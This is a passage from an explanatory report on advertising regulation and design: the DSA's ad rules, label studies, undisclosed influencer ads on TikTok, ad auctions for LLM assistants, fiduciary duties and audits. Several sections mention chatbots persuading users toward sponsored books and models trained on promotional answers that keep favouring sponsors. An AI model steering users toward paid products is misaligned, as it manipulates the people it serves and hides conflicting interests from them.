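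The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied in full since February 2024. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Act requires online platforms to label each ad and disclose on whose behalf it is shown, who paid for it and the main reasons a user is seeing it. Platforms can't target ads using profiles based on sensitive data, such as a person's health or religion. They also can't show ads based on profiling to users they are reasonably certain are under 18.

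Platforms must also explain the main criteria their recommender systems use, and the largest must offer a version of each system that doesn't rely on profiling. Payment can still influence that version, because sorting products by how much each seller paid doesn't require profiling users.

The European Commission has been preparing another law, the Digital Fairness Act, to address problems such as addictive design and misleading influencer marketing. In its work programme, the Commission scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would have to agree on a text before it became law.

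### Whether people recognise ads

In *An Empirical Investigation on Search Engine Ad Disclosure*, Lewandowski, Kerkmann and colleagues (2017) asked a representative sample of 1,000 German internet users to mark the ads and the organic results in screenshots of Google pages. Only 1.3% marked every area correctly, according to *Advertisement identification on search engine result pages* (2019). The test was strict, because missing one ad meant failing, but the result still suggests that few people can reliably tell the two apart.

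In a related experiment, *Are Ads on Google Search Engine Results Pages Labeled Clearly Enough?* (Lewandowski, Sünkler and Kerkmann, 2017) found that people who couldn't mark the ads correctly chose ads significantly more often. Confusion may have led them to click, but the researchers didn't control who was confused, and people who pay less attention to search pages might both miss the labels and click on whatever comes first.

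The design of a label affects how well it works. An FTC study published in 2017 found that modest changes to prominence and wording made ads much easier to recognise. The study was small. The agency tracked the eye movements of 48 participants, according to Manatt's *FTC Tests How Blurred the Ad Lines Are*. In an earlier experiment with 723 people, Benjamin Edelman and Duncan Gilchrist randomly varied the label on search ads. The label "Paid Advertisement" drew about 25% fewer ad clicks than "Sponsored links" or "Ads".

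### Whether labels change what people do

A person may make the same choice whether or not they recognise an ad. In *Native Advertising, Sponsorship Disclosure and Consumer Deception*, Sahni and Nair (2016) tested this on the restaurant app Zomato, with 265,975 users and 622 advertised restaurants. They randomly assigned users to one of six versions of the search page, all with the same organic results in the same order.

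| What the user saw | Visited the restaurant's page | Called the restaurant |
|---|---|---|
| No ad | 0.83% | 0.030% |
| Ad with no label | 1.10% | 0.031% |
| Ad labelled "Ad" | 1.15% | 0.068% |
| Ad labelled "Sponsored" | 1.17% | 0.052% |
| "Ad" label with a bright highlight | 1.14% | 0.047% |
| "Sponsored" label with a bright highlight | 1.26% | 0.058% |

In Sahni and Nair's study, people who saw ordinary ad labels behaved more like people who saw a highlighted ad than like people who saw no label. Sahni and Nair reasoned that the reverse would be true if ordinary labels were too weak. Labels also roughly doubled the number of calls to advertised restaurants. Most of the extra callers didn't click on the ad but reached the restaurant later through its organic listing. About 85% of people who clicked on an ad went on to look at other restaurants.

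This is good evidence that the ads weren't tricking people into calling, but weaker evidence that ordinary labels are clear enough. Calls were so rare that, going by the standard errors, adding the highlight could have changed their number by anything from a 44% fall to a 13% rise. The ads were also relevant to what people had searched for, and Sahni and Nair warn against assuming the same result where ads are annoying or out of place.

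The experiment also complicates the argument that labels protect users. Users seem to have taken the label as a sign of quality, as Nelson's theory predicts, but on a site with many scam ads the same inference would help the scammers.

Labels can help a user who would otherwise mistake a paid result for the platform's best guess. They don't lower a price that includes the cost of advertising or improve organic results that a platform has neglected. They may also be too weak to counter a persuasive chatbot. In the book-choice experiment, people chose sponsored books more than half the time even when the chatbot's recommendations were labeled.

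### Advertising outside the rules

The DSA counts content as an advertisement only if somebody pays the platform to promote it. If a make-up brand pays a TikTok creator to praise a lipstick and TikTok receives nothing for promoting the video, the video isn't an advertisement under the DSA. TikTok must give the creator a way to label it, but the DSA doesn't directly require TikTok to add a missing label.

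Solarova and colleagues tested the effect of this gap in December 2025. They set up pairs of automated TikTok accounts in Germany, one registered to a 16- or 17-year-old and the other to a 20- or 21-year-old. Each pair shared one interest, and the final analysis covered beauty, fitness and gaming. For an hour a day over ten days, the accounts watched, liked and saved videos that matched their interest and skipped the rest. A language model sorted the 7,095 videos TikTok showed them by whether each was commercial and how it was labelled.

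The three minors' accounts saw only 28 ads sold by TikTok, compared with 515 for the adults' accounts, and the researchers found no consistent sign that TikTok matched these ads to the minors' interests. But the minors' accounts also saw 237 commercial videos from creators and brands, and only 14 carried TikTok's disclosure label. About 92% of the 237 matched the interest of the account that saw them. On the beauty account, 92% of these commercial videos were about beauty, compared with 6% on the other two minors' accounts.

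The researchers conclude that minors still receive commercial content chosen by profiling. But the accounts had liked and saved videos on only one topic, so an ordinary recommender would have filled their feeds with videos on that topic, commercial or not. TikTok could produce these results without knowing which creators had been paid. The model also had to infer payment from what appeared on screen, and an enthusiastic unpaid review can look like a paid one. Two researchers checked 113 videos, and each agreed with the model's category for about 90% of them.

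The finding about missing labels is more robust than the one about profiling. Other EU consumer law already bans hidden marketing, yet Solarova and colleagues cite a European Commission finding that only 20% of influencers in the EU systematically disclose their marketing. They want the law to define advertising by its commercial purpose and to make platforms responsible for finding and correcting missing labels. That would extend disclosure to more of what users see, but platforms would have to judge when praise for a product is an ad, and they would sometimes get it wrong.

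### Keeping ads apart

Stopping ads from affecting anything else on the page is a stronger remedy than labeling them. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for AI assistants. The assistant first writes its answer without seeing any ads. An auction then chooses from ads the platform has already checked, and the system inserts them, marked as ads, between the sentences of the answer without changing those sentences. Xu and colleagues note that the FTC's policy against disguised advertising already requires clear marking.

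To avoid giving advertisers access to private conversations, the system lets them bid on broad categories. Suppose an airline bids $1 to appear beside text about flights and 10 cents beside text about hotels. If the platform judges that a gap in the answer is 80% likely to concern flights and 20% likely to concern hotels, it values the airline's ad there at 82 cents.

This design prevents advertisers from changing the advice but does little to improve the ads. For example, an ad for an overpriced flight can fit perfectly after a paragraph about flights. The design's measure of social welfare adds up the gains to advertisers and the platform and leaves out users.

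Separating ads from answers on the screen also isn't enough if the model later reads the ad, as the drug-ad study showed. Wu and Bao (2025), in *Advertising in AI systems*, identify a slower way for ads to influence answers. AI companies train models on users' reactions to earlier answers. If some of those answers contained promotional text and the company doesn't remove it carefully, later models could keep favouring the sponsor even when no ad is present.

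An ad-free subscription removes ads, but only for people who pay. When Meta introduced one in Europe in 2023, it cost €9.99 a month on the web. The Facebook experiment described earlier found that removing ads would probably be worth no more than about $3 a month to the median user, so few people would have reason to subscribe for that benefit alone. Selling subscriptions also gives the platform a reason to make the free version more annoying, as Pandora's experiments suggested.

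Paying a fee doesn't necessarily remove paid placement, and Amazon Prime members, for example, still see sponsored products. Subscribers who see no ads can still receive rankings designed to increase engagement or the company's margins, and they also pay any increase in product prices that advertising causes.

### Auctions that count what the user loses

Instead of keeping every ad out of the answer, a platform could admit only those that add more value than they remove. Han and Dai (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising*, work out a rule of this kind. Their assistant writes each passage using a source, which can be either an ad or organic material such as a Wikipedia page. An ad is eligible only if

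bid per click ≥ value of the organic material / relevance of the ad

where the value is scaled to match the units of the bid. The model assumes that click rates are proportional to relevance, so the rule compares the expected value of clicks on the ad with the value of the organic material.

Suppose someone asks how to descale a kettle. The organic material has a relevance of 0.65 and a scaled value of 30 cents. An ad for descaler has a relevance of 0.30, so its minimum bid is $1. An ad for a new kettle has a relevance of 0.05, so its minimum bid is $6. If the descaler company bids $2 and the kettle company bids $4, only the descaler ad is eligible.

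Eligible ads then compete with the organic material for each passage. The chance of choosing source i is proportional to

relevance × e^(score / λ)

Here the relevance scores of the remaining sources are rescaled to add up to 1. An ad's score is its rescaled relevance times its bid, and the organic material's score is its value, rescaled in the same way. The platform chooses λ, and a higher λ gives bids less influence. In the example, the descaler ad would supply the passage 32% of the time if bids had no influence, 39% of the time with λ at 1, and 57% of the time with λ at 0.3.

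In Han and Dai's experiments, this method brought in more revenue than an earlier auction and kept answers closer in meaning to ad-free answers. Closeness in meaning is a limited measure of quality, because replacing the best kettle with a worse one might change only a few words.

The rule also depends on the platform's own estimate of what the organic material is worth to the user. If the platform halves that estimate, every minimum bid halves too. Neglecting the organic material would have a similar effect. Even with an honest estimate, a kettle company that bids $7 passes the screen, because the rule has no separate term for what a bad purchase would cost the user.

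*Incentive-Aware Multi-Fidelity Optimization for Generative Advertising in Large Language Models* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes users into account more directly. Its system sets how strongly each advertiser can influence the answers, aiming to maximize the sum of advertiser value and user satisfaction. A language model trained to stand in for users estimates their satisfaction. Including satisfaction should discourage pushy answers, but in the book-choice experiment people were more satisfied with the persuasive chatbots than with an ordinary search page. A model that predicted their satisfaction accurately could therefore still give high scores to answers that steer users.

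Adding value to the advertiser and value to the user together also lets an advertiser's gain outweigh a user's loss. Wu and Bao instead propose a minimum standard, under which an answer with ads must be at least a set fraction as useful as the answer without them. The example from the start, where items A, B and C were worth 8, 7 and 5 to the user, shows the difference. Suppose recommending them is worth 0, 1 and 4 to their sellers.

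| Rule | Item recommended | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Highest value to the user | A | 8 |
| Highest total for user and seller | C | 5 |
| Highest value to the seller, if the user gets at least 80% of the best | B | 7 |
| The same, with a minimum of 60% | C | 5 |

Under the second rule, C wins because its total is 9, while A and B each total 8. An auction can thus maximise social welfare and still produce an adversarial ranking. An 80% minimum excludes C however much its seller offers, though users still lose a little with B. The minimum protects users better if the platform can estimate their benefit and somebody checks the estimate.

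### A duty of loyalty

Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, proposed a broader obligation in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016). A fiduciary is someone the law requires to act in another person's interest, such as a client's lawyer. Clients have to reveal private information and can't easily judge the lawyer's work. Balkin argues that users depend on online platforms in a similar way, so platforms should owe them duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty.

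A strict duty of loyalty would forbid a shop from recommending C when it knew that A was better for the user. It would apply whether the shop's reason was an advertising payment, a commission or its own profit margin, so it would cover steering that ad labels miss. Balkin's version of the duty would still let companies make money from targeted ads, but would forbid them from winning people's trust and then manipulating them.

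In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan and David Pozen criticise the idea that platforms should owe users a duty of loyalty, as doctors do to patients. They note that directors of American companies already owe duties to shareholders, whose interests can conflict with those of users. Most of Facebook's business is selling access to its users, whereas doctors don't normally depend on selling access to their patients. Khan and Pozen argue that a real duty of loyalty would threaten Facebook's business, while a weak one would change little and could distract lawmakers from limiting the companies' market power.

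Balkin answered that directors must obey the law even when it reduces profits, so a legal duty to users would take priority. That resolves most of the legal conflict but not the financial one, since the company would still earn more by steering users whenever it expected to get away with it.

Inderst and Ottaviani's model of commissions suggests how much a legal duty could achieve. In the earlier example, the adviser would recommend the better-paying product even to people whose chance of being better off with it was as low as 30%. If the threat of lawsuits raised the value that the adviser places on suitable advice from $100 to $400, that threshold would rise to 45%. This would stop most of the bad advice, but only if users noticed bad advice and courts could recognise it.

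### Rival recommenders

Some people propose privacy rules to stop platforms from manipulating people. These rules can prevent some uses of personal data, but a recommender needs information about its users to be helpful, and many people will share that information to get better recommendations. Privacy rules also don't stop a shop from selling the top position in its search results, since it can do that without knowing anything about the person searching.

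Giving users more control also offers limited protection, because few people change the settings, and those who do can still choose only among options the system has already selected. For example, someone who sorts a list of 20 kettles by price won't find a better one that the shop left out.

If several companies could each rank the same Facebook posts, users could switch to a different ranking without having to design one or losing access to their friends' posts. A company that filled its version with bad ads would risk losing users to a competitor. Facebook has little reason to allow such competition, so a law would probably have to require it to share data or work with rival services. Each rival would then need access to posts that people had shared only with friends, which creates a privacy problem.

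Rivals also need a different incentive. The Institute for New Economic Thinking argues that competition can be harmful when profits depend on targeted advertising, because companies that refuse to profile people fall behind. A choice between five recommenders funded by the same advertisers might therefore do little to protect users. Adding a subscription service would help more, since its results would have to be good enough to justify its price.

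Competition works best against harm that users notice, such as irrelevant ads or long searches. It works less well when the damage is slow or hard to trace, as with lead poisoning, which people can suffer for years without knowing the cause. Competition also leaves higher product prices in place if sellers have to advertise on every service.

### Audits

Independent auditors could look for the harms that users miss. The DSA requires the largest platforms to pay for an outside audit every year. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, published in late 2024. The auditors used methods from financial auditing, such as reading documents, interviewing managers and checking that a control worked at a particular moment. The paper found that auditors tested the same legal requirements in very different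 ways and with little technical depth.

A company's explanations of its recommendations can be a poor basis for an audit. Solarova and colleagues cite research on TikTok that used accounts that had never posted a comment. For 34% of the videos shown to these accounts, TikTok's explanation was that they had "commented on similar videos". An auditor who checked only that TikTok provided an explanation would have missed that it was false.

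One recommendation is to test platforms with simulated users, as in the TikTok study of minors. Such tests can reveal what a platform shows to different people, but an outsider can't tell whether a product came first because its seller paid or because other customers liked it. Auditors may also go easy on the companies that pay them. Rewarding rival auditors for finding mistakes might help, although the public would then have to decide which auditor to believe.

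The most useful audit of paid placement would take place inside the company, where the auditor could apply the zero-payment check described earlier to a random sample of real searches. This would reveal steering that no label discloses. The DSA gives auditors considerable freedom to choose their methods, so a regulator would probably have to require this check explicitly. The check would still miss market-wide price rises, and the auditor would have to estimate user value if the company had not done so.
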